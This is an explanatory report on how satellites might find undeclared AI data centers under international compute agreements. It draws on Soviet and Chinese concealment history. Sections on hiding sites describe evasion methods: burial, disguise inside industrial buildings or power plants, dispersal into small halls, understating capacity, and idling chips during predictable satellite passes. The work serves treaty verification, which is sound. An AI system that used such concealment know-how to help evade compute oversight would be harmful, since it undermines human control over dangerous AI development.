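# Hiding AI data centers from satellites: underground sites, disguise, converted buildings and dispersal

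## What satellites see of an AI data center

An AI data center is a building or campus filled with the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Researchers call these chips, and the calculations they can perform, compute. They often measure compute in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the performance of one H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia.

Several research groups fear catastrophic harm from the most powerful AI systems and have proposed international agreements to limit AI development. Most of these proposals work by controlling compute. A state that joined would declare its data centers and let others monitor them. The weak point is the undeclared facility, a site the state was required to report but did not. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into preventing misuse of monitored chips, steering new chips into monitored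 sites, and finding chips that are already elsewhere. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, which would leave inspectors seeing only what a state chooses to show them.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favors tracking chips from the factory over searching for buildings, because few companies make the chips and a covert data center may be hard to find. But millions of chips have already left the factory, and someone has to locate those when an agreement starts. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes this the task of its first day, starting with every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents. Overhead detection, which means finding or identifying a site from satellites or aircraft,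 suits that task because satellites, unlike aircraft, need no permission from the state below.

### Optical, radar and thermal images

Optical satellites record reflected visible and near-infrared sunlight, producing images that look like photographs from above. The detail visible depends on resolution, the width of ground in one pixel. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free and frequent images at ten metres, enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Recognising the equipment around a large data center takes a resolution of about 50 centimetres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Counting the fans on a cooling unit takes 30 centimetres or less, according to *Methodology*, a guide by Epoch AI, the non-profit institute that publishes a map of such sites. Commercial images cost roughly $15 to several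 hundred dollars per square kilometre. Optical satellites need daylight and cannot see through clouds or roofs.

Synthetic aperture radar sends microwave pulses and builds an image from the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. Analysts already use it to monitor shipyards and to classify ships that have switched off their transponders. Its value for data centers is less clear, and the Federation of American Scientists lists it among the subjects for further research. Radar doesn't measure temperature, so it should be more useful for watching construction than for telling whether a finished site is running.

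Thermal infrared imaging measures the heat that surfaces radiate. Until recently its resolution was too coarse to distinguish individual pieces of equipment: a thermal pixel from the American Landsat 8 satellite is 100 metres across. In March 2026 the British company SatVu launched HotSat-2, which has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres by day and night. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* tells investors that such images show which substation units, cooling units and generators are under load, which is plausible but is a vendor's claim. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls infrared particularly promising for detecting concealed data centers because computing hardware gives off heat that is difficult to mask, but it also lists pumping the heat into a large body of water as an evasion technique.

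### Construction, power and cooling

A signature is any trace of a facility that outsiders can observe, and the earliest is bare earth. The Federation of American Scientists used satellite images to follow a 100-megawatt data center that the company Khazna is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Images from May 2024 show two fenced construction yards. A perimeter was visible by 14 October, the day before Khazna announced that it had broken ground. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from that month shows unfinished foundations and open ground at the eastern end.

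Construction is also the only time when a satellite can see inside the building. Before the roof goes on, the foundations may show where the rows of server racks will stand. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months to complete, which leaves plenty of time to photograph the interior. But xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reportedly built the first stage of its Colossus site in Memphis in 122 days, and an observer who checked the area twice a year could have missed most of the work.

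Satellite images can also show a data center's power equipment. In the United States a substation, where transformers step down the voltage from the grid, usually looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on it. In China and the Gulf, operators often put substations indoors, though cables may still reveal them. Gas turbines have round exhaust stacks. Backup generators, mostly diesel, stand in rows of plain rectangular boxes along the halls. Analysts can count this equipment. In spring 2025 campaigners commissioned a flight over xAI's Colossus site and photographed 35 gas turbines, where the company had been offered permits for 15. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines.

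Electricity records are another way to learn the same facts, since a data center draws a high and nearly constant load. But smelters, paper mills and bitcoin mines have similar loads, and utilities may not share their records. A site with its own generators leaves no such record.

Analysts value cooling equipment most as a sign of an AI data center, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains why it has to stand outdoors. A current Nvidia rack holds 72 chips in a cabinet a little over two metres tall, with a footprint of about half a square metre. It uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Air cannot carry that much heat out of so small a space, so a liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water, which takes it outside. There the heat leaves through cooling towers, which evaporate water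 under a few large fans, or through air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes with many small fans on top.

Epoch AI uses the type of cooling unit and the number and size of its fans to estimate how much power a building can use. At one Google building in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly what a permit for the site implied. It estimates that four in five of its figures for computing power draw are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The larger errors come from misidentifying the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Some sites have little visible equipment to count. Amazon's standard halls, for example, can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious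 fans outside. This is a result of their design rather than an attempt to hide them, and Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips get denser.

### Heat, deliveries and staff

The reference facility in this report is a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, an example taken from *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). That is roughly the compute behind xAI's Grok 4 model of 2025. The chips draw about 70 megawatts, and the rest of the servers and the network switches bring the total to about 150 megawatts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives the same ratio for Colossus in March 2025, with 200,000 chips and 300 megawatts. The reference facility is large but no longer exceptional, since a single building at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, needs about as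 much power.

Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. An aluminium smelter stores part of its energy in the metal it ships, but a data center ships only data, and the energy that leaves through its fibre cables is negligible. In steady operation, then,

heat leaving the site ≈ electricity entering it ≈ 150 megawatts,

or 3,600 megawatt-hours a day. If the heat stays inside, the halls warm up until the chips shut down. A roof, a metre of soil or a mountain on top changes where the heat comes out and how concentrated it is, but not the amount. Some rough arithmetic gives the scale. Water that left the site ten degrees warmer than it came in would have to flow at about 3.6 cubic metres per second. If evaporation did all the work, more than 5,000 tonnes of water would go into the air every day.

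The 150 megawatts is capacity, and Epoch AI's *data centers* page puts average consumption at 60 to 80 percent of capacity, which would be 90 to 120 megawatts here. Pilz and colleagues found that computing performance per watt in leading systems rose by a factor of 1.34 a year, so the same compute on chips one year newer needs about a quarter less power. Even a perfect measurement of heat would therefore give a site's power but only a range for its compute. It also wouldn't show that the site is a data center, since many factories release as much heat.

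Deliveries and staff are the weakest signature from above. A few thousand people worked on the Abilene site during construction, but once a data center is running, a satellite sees parked cars, which show only that people work there. Trucks at loading bays suggest a warehouse, if anything. The operator can't easily do without staff, however. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, the reference facility would have one every half hour. Many faults in such clusters need a technician to reseat a plug or clean a fibre, so staff must keep coming and going for as long as the site trains models, and any of them may tell outsiders about it.

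### What a search turns up

These signatures are weaker at smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the smallest data center satellites can identify has around 10,000 H100-equivalents, which they equate to 10 megawatts. A site of that size fits into about 2,000 square metres and needs an array of cooling towers, which is unusual for such a small building. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the chillers look like those of a hospital or a hotel. At 100, the facility fits into a 12-metre shipping container.

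In 2025, Joshua Clymer built a classifier to recognise data centers in satellite images. It identified every site above 10 megawatts in its small sample but missed all four smaller ones. The results don't account for owners trying to hide their sites. They also don't show how many warehouses the classifier would wrongly flag across a whole country. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably identify even very large data centers without already knowing where to look, because the buildings may be too generic.

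Epoch AI's researchers usually start from a lead, such as a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or an entry in someone else's database. They then use satellite images to narrow the search. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Permits provide further details. Air-quality permits are especially useful in the United States, because backup diesel generators normally require one and the application often gives their number and power. The researchers sometimes find other sites along the way, as when they were looking for part of a Meta data center in New Albany, Ohio, and found new Amazon and Microsoft ones.

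The map covered an estimated 15 percent of the world's AI compute in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 16 September 2026 the figure was 44 percent across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and on 3 December it was 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent.

The other 54 percent is unmapped, which does not mean it is hidden. Epoch AI compares the compute on its map with an estimate of all the AI chips in use, and the width of the interval shows how uncertain that comparison is. The map also deliberately concentrates on large data centers, mostly in the United States, that started up in 2024 or later. Sites under 100 megawatts often go unnoticed and could add up to a good deal of compute. Many local governments, especially outside the United States, put no permits online. An earlier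 dataset by Pilz and colleagues captured only 10 to 20 percent of AI supercomputer capacity, which they attributed to uneven public reporting. An undeclared facility would be in the unmapped share, along with thousands of ordinary server halls that nobody has had a reason to look up. A treaty would change this by requiring states to provide a list of their data centers, and a likely data center missing from the list would at least call for an explanation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) accordingly treats satellite images as most useful in combination with inspections of suspect sites.

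### Hiding the site, its purpose or its size

A government can hide a data center entirely, leave the building visible but pass it off as something else, such as a factory, or admit to the data center but hide its size. The third option deserves more attention than it gets, because estimates of power from cooling equipment may be off by a factor of 1.4. A site declared at 150 megawatts could therefore have 60 more, enough for another 40,000 H100-equivalents at the reference facility's ratio of power to chips. Satellites cannot settle whether that extra capacity exists, but inspectors who count chips can.

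Intelligence analysts distinguish denial from deception. Denial keeps an observer from seeing a signature, as when a roof covers a row of chillers. Deception lets the observer see something and draw a false conclusion from it. Denial can do only so much for a large site, because 150 megawatts of heat must leave it somewhere. The operator has to either spread that heat too thinly for any sensor to detect or make observers believe it comes from something else.

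States have four main ways to hide a data center. Burial in a mine, tunnel or cavern hides the halls but leaves entrances, a power supply, an outlet for heat and, if the cavern is new, a large amount of excavated rock. Seismic sensors can help confirm what is below, but only from close by. Disguise makes the power and cooling equipment look ordinary, for instance by placing the data center inside a power plant, where heavy cables and waste heat are normal.

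Putting a data center in an ordinary industrial building avoids most of the signs of construction that satellites can see. Teague and colleagues consider this the easiest way to hide one, easier than burying it and much easier than placing it on the seabed, because equipment can arrive in ordinary shipments and workers attract no notice. They add that, once it exists, such a site may be easier to detect than one under water. Researchers disagree about whether a state could hide a facility of the reference size by any of these means.

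Dispersal splits one large cluster among many small sites. If a 150-megawatt cluster were split into fifteen halls of 10 megawatts, each would be near the limit of what Clymer's classifier could recognise, and halls of one megawatt would be far below it. The total heat stays the same, but each site releases only a small part of it. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large training run over a network, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centers.

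## Soviet reactors inside a mountain at Krasnoyarsk-26

In 1950 the Soviet Union began digging a factory into a mountain beside the Yenisei river in Siberia, about 50 kilometres downstream from Krasnoyarsk, to make plutonium for nuclear weapons. Reactors make plutonium by irradiating uranium, and a reprocessing plant then dissolves the used fuel to extract it. NTI's *Mining and Chemical Combine (GKhK)* lists three reactors, a reprocessing plant and stores for nuclear material at the site, all underground. Published accounts usually put the reactor halls 200 to 250 metres below the surface. Like a data center, the plant produced far more heat than its halls could absorb.

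The first reactor started in 1958 and made only plutonium. The second started in 1961 and was also meant to generate electricity, but according to Nuclear Engineering International it never did, because builders had not completed its power plant. The third started in December 1963 and supplied heat and electricity as well as plutonium. It ran until April 2010, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia starts decommissioning plutonium-producing reactor*. PBS cites estimates that the site made more than 45 tons of weapons-grade plutonium.

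Prisoners supplied much of the labour. Bukharin counts more than 27,000 of them at the site in 1953 in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*. Any prisoner could inform, so the security police sent only those with at least three years left to serve to nuclear sites. When the work ended, the prisoners finished their sentences in the remote camps at Vorkuta and then went to the far north or Central Asia. Soldiers on these projects promised in writing to keep silent for 25 years. The permanent staff were not allowed to tell outsiders the name of a nearby town or river, and at first they needed the security director's approval for every trip out.

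### Protection and concealment

Bukharin gives two reasons why Soviet planners put their nuclear sites deep in the forests: to hide them from spies and to help them survive an atomic attack. Two hundred metres of rock was good protection against bombs, but it did less to hide the plant, because the town, the railway yards and the heating plants stayed outside. The Soviet Union also built plutonium reactors above ground, at Ozersk in the Urals and near Tomsk, so it evidently tolerated the risk that American analysts would see them. Protection from bombs was therefore probably the main reason for building inside the mountain. A state might likewise bury a declared data center just to protect it from bombs, so a tunnel would not by itself be evidence of a violation.

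Soviet planners worried about concealment, and heat was one of their concerns from the start. In November 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the bomb project, wrote to the security chief Lavrenti Beria about the first plutonium plant, which became Ozersk. Kurchatov expected the water in its cooling towers to reach about 80 °C and the steam to reveal the plant, especially in winter. A site beside a lake would need no towers. Others objected that pilots could navigate by the lake, but Kurchatov replied that the area was full of lakes of a similar shape, and the plant was moved to the shore. At Krasnoyarsk-26 the Yenisei River likewise removed the need for cooling towers.

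### A city missing from the map

The Soviet Union put its most sensitive nuclear work in ten closed cities, which outsiders could not enter and which did not appear on any map. Each was known publicly only by the name of another town and a postbox number. Krasnoyarsk-26, now Zheleznogorsk, was one of them. *Saga of the Siberian Plutonium* gives its population as 70,000. The CIA called it Dodonovo, after a nearby settlement.

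A city of that size was visible from above even though it was left off the map. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Dodonovo Atomic Energy Complex* (1970) describes the residential and industrial area as a strip about 16 kilometres long and two wide. The center, which analysed aerial and satellite images for American intelligence, listed housing, garden plots, greenhouses, fire stations, a river port and a concrete plant. A security fence with guarded gates surrounded the area. An ordinary Siberian town might have had all of these except the fence, so the effort to keep the place secret showed that it was important.

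Steam pipes and power lines connected the town to the mountain. One heating plant sent steam to a railway tunnel entrance on the south side, and a second, built in 1962 and 1963, sent steam to the utility tunnels. The main substation supplied the underground area with power, as did a smaller one through two 35-kilovolt lines. Analysts also recognised the remains of a labour camp, which they linked to the excavation. All of this showed that something large was operating under the rock. The report does not mention excavated rock or ice-free water on the river, but it covers the town rather than the tunnel mouths. Censors blacked out the dates on which analysts first saw each feature, so the order of the discoveries is still secret.

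### From suspicion to identification

For years the obstacle was getting a camera over the Soviet Union. In *Mission to Birch Woods*, the CIA analyst Henry Lowenhaupt recalls a 1949 plan to fly a B-25 bomber from Iran across the Urals and ditch it beside an aircraft carrier in the Barents Sea. Secretary of State Dean Acheson refused permission. The high-altitude U-2 spy plane later made such flights practical, and on 27 May 1957 atomic sites near Krasnoyarsk were added to the list of reconnaissance targets. Lowenhaupt found that even with photographs, analysts had trouble understanding unfamiliar Soviet engineering.

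Burr (2018), in *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957*, published a CIA report based on the account of a witness, possibly a returned German prisoner of war, who had been at the plant in mid-1957. The witness described eight watchtowers and a plant that was "entirely underground". Heat poured out of the elevator shaft all day, and sweating workers went to a free buffet for milk. Some people there were convinced that it was an atomic plant, although a regulation forbade the guards to speculate about it. They were right, but the heat could not have come from a reactor, because none ran there until 1958. It perhaps came from machinery or the steam pipes.

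The CIA therefore had the right place before the plant made any plutonium. Confirming the site's purpose took much longer. *The Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023), an archive's summary of an American intelligence estimate from about 1961, names only two identified plutonium sites, near Kyshtym in the Urals and north of Tomsk. The analysts accepted that there might be others, but the evidence was insufficient. By then the first reactor at Krasnoyarsk-26 had been running for about three years.

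The CORONA spy satellites took pictures from 1960 to 1972, and the National Security Archive lists plutonium plants among their targets. In January 1965, the CIA's *Photographic Enlargements of the Dodonovo Atomic Energy Complex, USSR* (1965) accompanied two greatly enlarged pictures for the agency's nuclear energy division. Bukharin, drawing on an intelligence estimate of May 1965, writes that the United States had by that year correctly identified every Soviet center producing material for bombs. Confirmation came between four and eight years after the first request for photographs.

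### What the pictures could not settle

Analysts remained unsure about much of what they could see. Next to the town stood two walled groups of factory buildings, and the interpretation center followed their growth closely enough to date individual buildings to 1964. It noted gantry cranes, flat wagons and some round-roofed railway cars about 21 metres long. It could not determine what the buildings were for, though some resembled machine shops and storage buildings. The reactors were even harder to judge because nobody could photograph them. In the early 1990s, American accounts still described them as heavy-water reactors, although they were graphite reactors cooled with ordinary water.

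The most important unknown was how much plutonium the reactors made. A reactor of this kind makes a little under a gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat, so analysts could have calculated its output from a good measurement of its heat. *Somewhere in Siberia* describes how analysts studied the cooling towers in a Soviet film of the power station near Tomsk. If three towers each got rid of 200 megawatts while the station generated 100 megawatts of electricity, its efficiency was about 15 percent rather than 22, which suggested a reactor built mainly for plutonium. At Krasnoyarsk-26 the heat went into the river, and there were no reactor cooling towers to study.

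Watching trains would have revealed little about the reactors. *Russian/Soviet Nuclear Warhead Production*, a 1993 report, assumes that the last reactor working at the site had a power of 2,000 megawatts and ran at 80 percent of capacity. On those figures it used 1,168 tonnes of uranium a year, which would fit into about twenty ordinary freight wagons. An observer could easily miss these among the trains serving a city. The used fuel did not need to leave the mountain, because the reprocessing plant was also inside.

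Uranium enrichment posed a similar problem for analysts and is a closer parallel to computing. Enrichment plants raise the share of the uranium isotope that bombs need, and the older Soviet plants used enormous amounts of electricity. By 1965, according to Bukharin, American analysts had reasonable estimates of the plants' electricity use from images and studies of the grid. They did not know how efficiently the plants used it, so their estimates of output stayed very uncertain. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was switching to centrifuges, which need far less power. A pilot plant opened at Novouralsk in 1957, and a full industrial plant was operating by 1964. In an estimate that year, American analysts judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely. A switch to newer chips could similarly mislead someone watching a data center's power supply.

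### How much the river warmed

It takes 4.18 megajoules to warm a cubic metre of water by one degree. For heat that mixes through a whole river, then,

average warming (°C) = heat (megawatts) ÷ (flow in cubic metres per second × 4.18).

The Yenisei near Krasnoyarsk carries roughly 3,000 cubic metres a second on average, and 1,000 is a more cautious figure for a dry period. The table compares the reference facility with the three reactors, assuming each had a power of 2,000 megawatts, the figure the 1993 report gives for the last one.

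| Source of heat | Megawatts | Warming at 1,000 m³/s | Warming at 3,000 m³/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference facility | 150 | 0.04 °C | 0.01 °C |
| One reactor, average over a year | 1,600 | 0.38 °C | 0.13 °C |
| One reactor, full power | 2,000 | 0.48 °C | 0.16 °C |
| Three reactors, full power | 6,000 | 1.44 °C | 0.48 °C |

The reactor figures are somewhat too high, because the third reactor sent part of its heat to buildings and converted some to electricity. Even so, one reactor would have warmed the whole river by only about half a degree at low flow. The data center would warm it by a few hundredths of a degree, too little to distinguish from the hourly changes caused by weather.

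Near the outfall the water is much warmer than these averages. A reactor that took in water at 5 °C and released it at 80 °C, the temperature Kurchatov had expected at the first plant, would need only 6.4 cubic metres a second. That water would enter the river 75 degrees warmer than its surroundings, and would still be 7.5 degrees warmer after mixing with nine times its own volume. Warm water floats and tends to follow the bank, so it can travel many kilometres before it mixes across a wide river.

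The reference facility would also have a plume, but a narrow one. Its heat could warm 36 cubic metres of river water a second by one degree. In a layer two metres deep moving at a metre a second, that water would form a strip 18 metres wide. The same calculation gives about 240 metres for one reactor. Landsat 8, with its 100-metre thermal pixels, would have a fair chance of showing the reactor's plume but would probably miss the data center's. HotSat-2 could resolve either. No satellite of the 1960s had a thermal sensor nearly as sharp.

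A gap in the river ice could reveal even the smaller source without a thermal camera. Open water loses roughly 500 watts per square metre in a hard frost, so 150 megawatts could keep at most about 0.3 square kilometres free of ice. That might be a channel 100 metres wide and three kilometres long, large enough to show in Sentinel-2 images. A full-power reactor could keep about four square kilometres open. Open water is no longer a useful clue on this part of the Yenisei, because a hydroelectric dam upstream of Krasnoyarsk has released water from deep in its reservoir since the late 1960s, keeping a long stretch of the river open through the winter.

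### How far the case applies to data centers

The reference facility gives off about a fortieth as much heat as the three reactors combined, and no radioactivity. Radioactive traces escaped from Krasnoyarsk-26 even though it was inside a mountain. Its cooling water passed through the reactors and returned to the river, and in 1990 investigators followed the contamination for more than 800 kilometres downstream. Reprocessing also releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas, and the 1993 report assumes that all of it was released through the stack. In principle, inspectors can use such traces to show what a plant does and even to estimate how much it has made, whereas warm water from a data center contains no trace of the work its chips have done.

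The power supply, however, could reveal a data center more easily than it did the reactors, because a reactor makes its heat from fuel delivered by rail, while a data center's heat comes from the electricity it uses. Analysts saw two 35-kilovolt lines running to the underground area. By a rough estimate, the two lines together could carry perhaps 40 megawatts, and the reference facility would need nearly four times that. A state would have to bring in a higher-capacity line or generate the power inside the mountain.

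A data center also does not need a closed city. Abilene had a few thousand builders, far fewer than the number of prisoners alone at Krasnoyarsk-26, and a running site needs even fewer people. Verifiers therefore could not count on finding a fenced town of 70,000. With fewer people to keep quiet, a state could do without most of the Soviet system of exile and censorship, although the witness of 1957 shows that one person may be enough to reveal a site.

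Digging could still take a long time. Eight years passed between the start of construction at Krasnoyarsk-26 and the first reactor, and on that schedule today's satellites would have years to detect work on a new cavern. The finished site would still be useful, because chips improve in the meantime. At the rate that Pilz and colleagues measured, 150 megawatts would run about ten times as much compute at the end of the eight years as at the beginning. A state that already had a suitable mine or tunnel could skip most of the wait.

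## Soviet deception in Cuba and China's covered missile silos

The builders of Krasnoyarsk-26 worked for eight years before the first reactor started. When the Soviet Union tried to hide nuclear missiles in Cuba in 1962, it had only a few months and no mountain to put them in. Its planners relied on maskirovka, the Soviet and Russian doctrine of military deception. According to *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hansen, 2002), the doctrine's central aim is to mislead an opponent about the nature, size and timing of an operation.

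Maskirovka combines several methods. Concealment hides an object, as when a crew stows a missile in a ship's hold. Imitation makes the object look harmless. Decoys are fake objects for an observer to count, and false routines are fake activity, such as trucks driving around an empty base. Disinformation spreads a false story through diplomats, newspapers and rumour. American photo interpreters used narrower terms. The CIA's *Communist Defense Aerial Surveillance* distinguishes concealment, which uses only the existing surroundings, from camouflage, which adds material to change how an object looks from above.

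### The voyage to Cuba

The first missiles to reach Cuba were SS-4s, with a range of up to 2,500 kilometres. Initially, only five officers of the Soviet General Staff planned the operation, and they wrote the plan by hand. Officials carried every message in person because the planners did not trust even coded radio. They named the operation Anadyr, after a river in the far north-east of Siberia, and issued many units with skis and fleece-lined parkas. Missile engineers heard that they were going to an island in the Arctic.

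The ships sailed from eight ports. Crews boarded up military equipment on deck to look like part of the ship, and covered crated missiles and launchers with metal sheets to hide them from infrared photography. Tractors and harvesters stood in plain view. The troops stayed below in heat of about 50 °C and came up in small groups for a few minutes at night. Captains learned their destination from a sealed envelope opened at sea. They declared less cargo than they carried, and many gave their destination as Conakry, in Guinea.

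None of this hid the number of ships. By late August the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, had counted 57 voyages to Cuba in little more than a month and noticed the false declarations. Some American experts guessed that one freighter, the *Poltava*, had missiles deep in its hold, because the Soviet Union tended to ship missiles in vessels with large hatches.

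At the Cuban port of Mariel, Soviet builders put a cinder-block wall around the unloading area, and people living within a mile of the waterfront had to move out. The first SS-4 missiles arrived there on 8 September. Dockers unloaded weapons at night and anything that looked like farm machinery during the day, while Radio Moscow reported deliveries of machine tools, wheat and fertiliser. By late October about 41,900 Soviet personnel were in Cuba, four times the American estimate.

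The missiles were harder to hide on the roads. The carriers travelled at night, but they knocked down telephone poles and mailboxes, and some peasants' shacks had to be removed so that carriers could turn corners. Many Cubans knew that something very large had passed. Cuban intelligence had intercepted some 17,000 letters that mentioned Soviet troops or missiles, and in late September it let them go on to Miami. The planners also leaked accurate reports through exile groups that the CIA did not trust. The CIA ignored both the letters and the leaks. American analysts had already sifted through false stories of weapons in caves and Chinese troops on the island, and they were inclined to disbelieve new reports. Hansen's evidence that the letters and leaks were a deliberate scheme comes from one former Cuban intelligence officer, so the intent is less certain than the outcome.

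Still, a few eyewitness reports got through in September. They described convoys of very long trailers under canvas, one of them heading towards San Cristóbal in western Cuba, and helped put the area on the list for aerial photography.

### Launch sites in the open

Sharaf Rashidov, the politician who led the first Soviet delegation to Cuba, assured Moscow that the missiles would blend in with the palm trees. General Anatoli Gribkov, who worked on the plan, thought that only someone with no military experience could believe this. Wooded sites were preferable under maskirovka doctrine, but Cuba's woods were mostly thin clusters of palms or low scrub. An SS-4 launcher needed a large concrete slab, several buildings, fuel trucks and hundreds of metres of thick cable. The sites had no fences or walls. Canvas could cover a missile trailer but could not hide its size.

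On 14 October Major Richard Heyser flew a U-2 over the San Cristóbal area and took 928 photographs in six minutes. They gave the United States its first confirmation of the missiles, 36 days after the first ones arrived in Cuba. The delay was partly because the Americans had avoided flying over western Cuba for more than five weeks, for fear of losing a U-2 to the new anti-aircraft missiles there.

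The photo interpreters could identify the sites quickly because they knew the SS-4 from parades in Moscow and had earlier pictures of missile sites in the Soviet Union. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for Britain and the United States, had supplied technical manuals for the missile, which also helped analysts judge how soon each site would be ready. The nuclear warheads had arrived on a ship that docked on 4 October, but analysts could not tell this from the photographs.

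Soviet troops began to hide the missiles from the air only after President Kennedy announced their discovery on 22 October. They covered them with nets and with tarpaulins daubed in paint or mud. This may have made the missiles harder to count, but it could no longer hide the deployment. Hansen blames the early optimism, which nobody challenged, and the lack of maskirovka specialists in the units. Secrecy may have made this worse by leaving few people in a position to object.

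The operation hid the missiles while they were being moved, but not once they were in place. A covert data center would have a similar weakness. Its chips could arrive in ordinary trucks over many months, but the site would have to get rid of 150 megawatts of heat in the same place every day.

### Soviet measures against satellites

Starting in 1960, American satellites photographed the Soviet Union from orbits that Soviet trackers could predict. In 1966 a Soviet general wrote about this in a secret military journal, and the CIA obtained the article. In *Problems of Camouflaging the Air Defense Forces of the Country*, Sozinov (1974) proposed warning headquarters of each pass up to three days ahead and individual units at least one day ahead. When a photographic satellite came over, troops would cover their equipment and keep off the roads. Other soldiers would drive around dummy positions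 and act as if they were on duty.

Sozinov acknowledged that roads gave away every large air defence site and that attempts to hide long stretches of road usually failed. At sites for the Soviet SA-2 anti-aircraft missile, for example, six launchers stood in a ring around a radar, and the tracks between them often formed a six-pointed star. A photo interpreter who had seen one such site could recognise the next at a glance, even with nets over the launchers. Sozinov also advised keeping inflatable dummies in store until war threatened, because they were expensive and people on the ground might notice them.

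An accident of American scheduling provided evidence that the timed covers worked. In the 1970s the United States flew two photographic satellites in different kinds of orbit. HEXAGON photographed wide areas, and GAMBIT took sharper pictures of small ones. *Breakout Warning* (Perry 1977), a study for the American arms control agency, reports that the two satellites twice exchanged orbits. The first exchange apparently confused the Soviet trackers, and GAMBIT photographed equipment and activity that Soviet crews had previously hidden from it. From 1975 the trackers could tell the satellites apart again, and crews then left some items in view of HEXAGON but covered or removed them for GAMBIT.

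The trackers may have had help from spies. *Breakout Part I*, a companion study by Harris, describes a Soviet warning system called OMEGA. When the first HEXAGON satellite was launched, Soviet operators immediately entered its basic mission and the width of its images into the system, which suggested they had known about it beforehand.

Hiding things only while a satellite passes works for objects a crew can move or cover in a few minutes. Perry thought large construction projects were much harder to hide, because only 60 to 90 days a year, in short stretches, passed without either satellite overhead. The gaps are now far shorter, since commercial companies photograph many places almost daily. A data center could idle its chips or let heat build up indoors while a thermal satellite passed, though its cooling towers and transformers would still be outside. Verifiers should therefore not conclude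 much from a single cool image taken at a predictable time.

Fixed roofs hid Soviet activity for longer, but they usually hid only details. At the Severodvinsk shipyard in 1981, arched roof panels concealed a submarine's propulsion system, according to the CIA's *Activity at Severodvinsk Shipyard Complex 1 August*. Analysts still followed submarines' movements through the yard.

Perry's most awkward case involved little or no deception. The Soviets built underground grain stores, and satellites photographed the construction for several years. Analysts did not understand what the sites were, and may not have noticed them, until émigrés described them. Perry concluded that a secret site that looked ordinary might escape attention, and added that the Soviet Union had many large light-industry buildings whose interiors satellites could not photograph.

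Harris points out that nobody can say how often Soviet concealment succeeded, because the known cases are only those that analysts eventually uncovered. American governments drew different conclusions from this incomplete record. In a July 1979 report, printed with a U.S. Senate hearing, the State Department said that Soviet concealment had grown substantially in 1974 but had never prevented the United States from checking compliance with the 1972 arms agreements. Four years later President Reagan signed a directive, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, that credited maskirovka with "previously unsuspected success". Many of the discoveries behind this assessment came from re-examining intelligence collected over many years. The two judgements may both be right, because the 1972 agreements chiefly limited launchers and large radars, which are hard to hide, while the directive covered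 military programmes of every kind.

### The domes in the Chinese desert

Chinese builders also put covers over missile sites, and in 2021 the covers led independent analysts to them. In 2019 Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists found new missile silos, which are vertical concrete shafts with heavy lids, at a training area near Jilantai in northern China. A satellite image from that summer showed one of them uncovered, as a hole six metres wide inside a shallower one about 15 metres wide. The next month a shelter stood over it. By early 2021 inflatable domes covered ten more sites there, so analysts knew that such a dome probably hid a silo.

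Decker Eveleth, an incoming student at the Middlebury Institute in California, found the same shelters in the desert near Yumen, in Gansu province. Lewis and Eveleth (2021), in *Chinese ICBM Silos*, counted 120 silos under construction, about three kilometres apart, across some 1,800 square kilometres. Trenches, presumably for cables, connected groups of ten silos to what may be launch control centers. At some sites a circular pit was visible before the dome went up. The Washington Post made the discovery public on 30 June in an article reprinted by the Anchorage Daily News as *China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (2021).

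Coverage mattered more than sharpness in this search. A high-resolution image covers about 80 square kilometres, so photographing the whole field once would have taken more than twenty, and an analyst would first have needed a reason to order them. Eveleth used images from the American company Planet, whose small satellites photographed the area almost daily at three-metre resolution. At that resolution, a dome of 4,125 square metres fills about 460 pixels. All 120 domes together would cover about 0.03 percent of the field. The finders still missed some early work at first, dating the start of construction to after February 2021 until older images showed that it began in March 2020.

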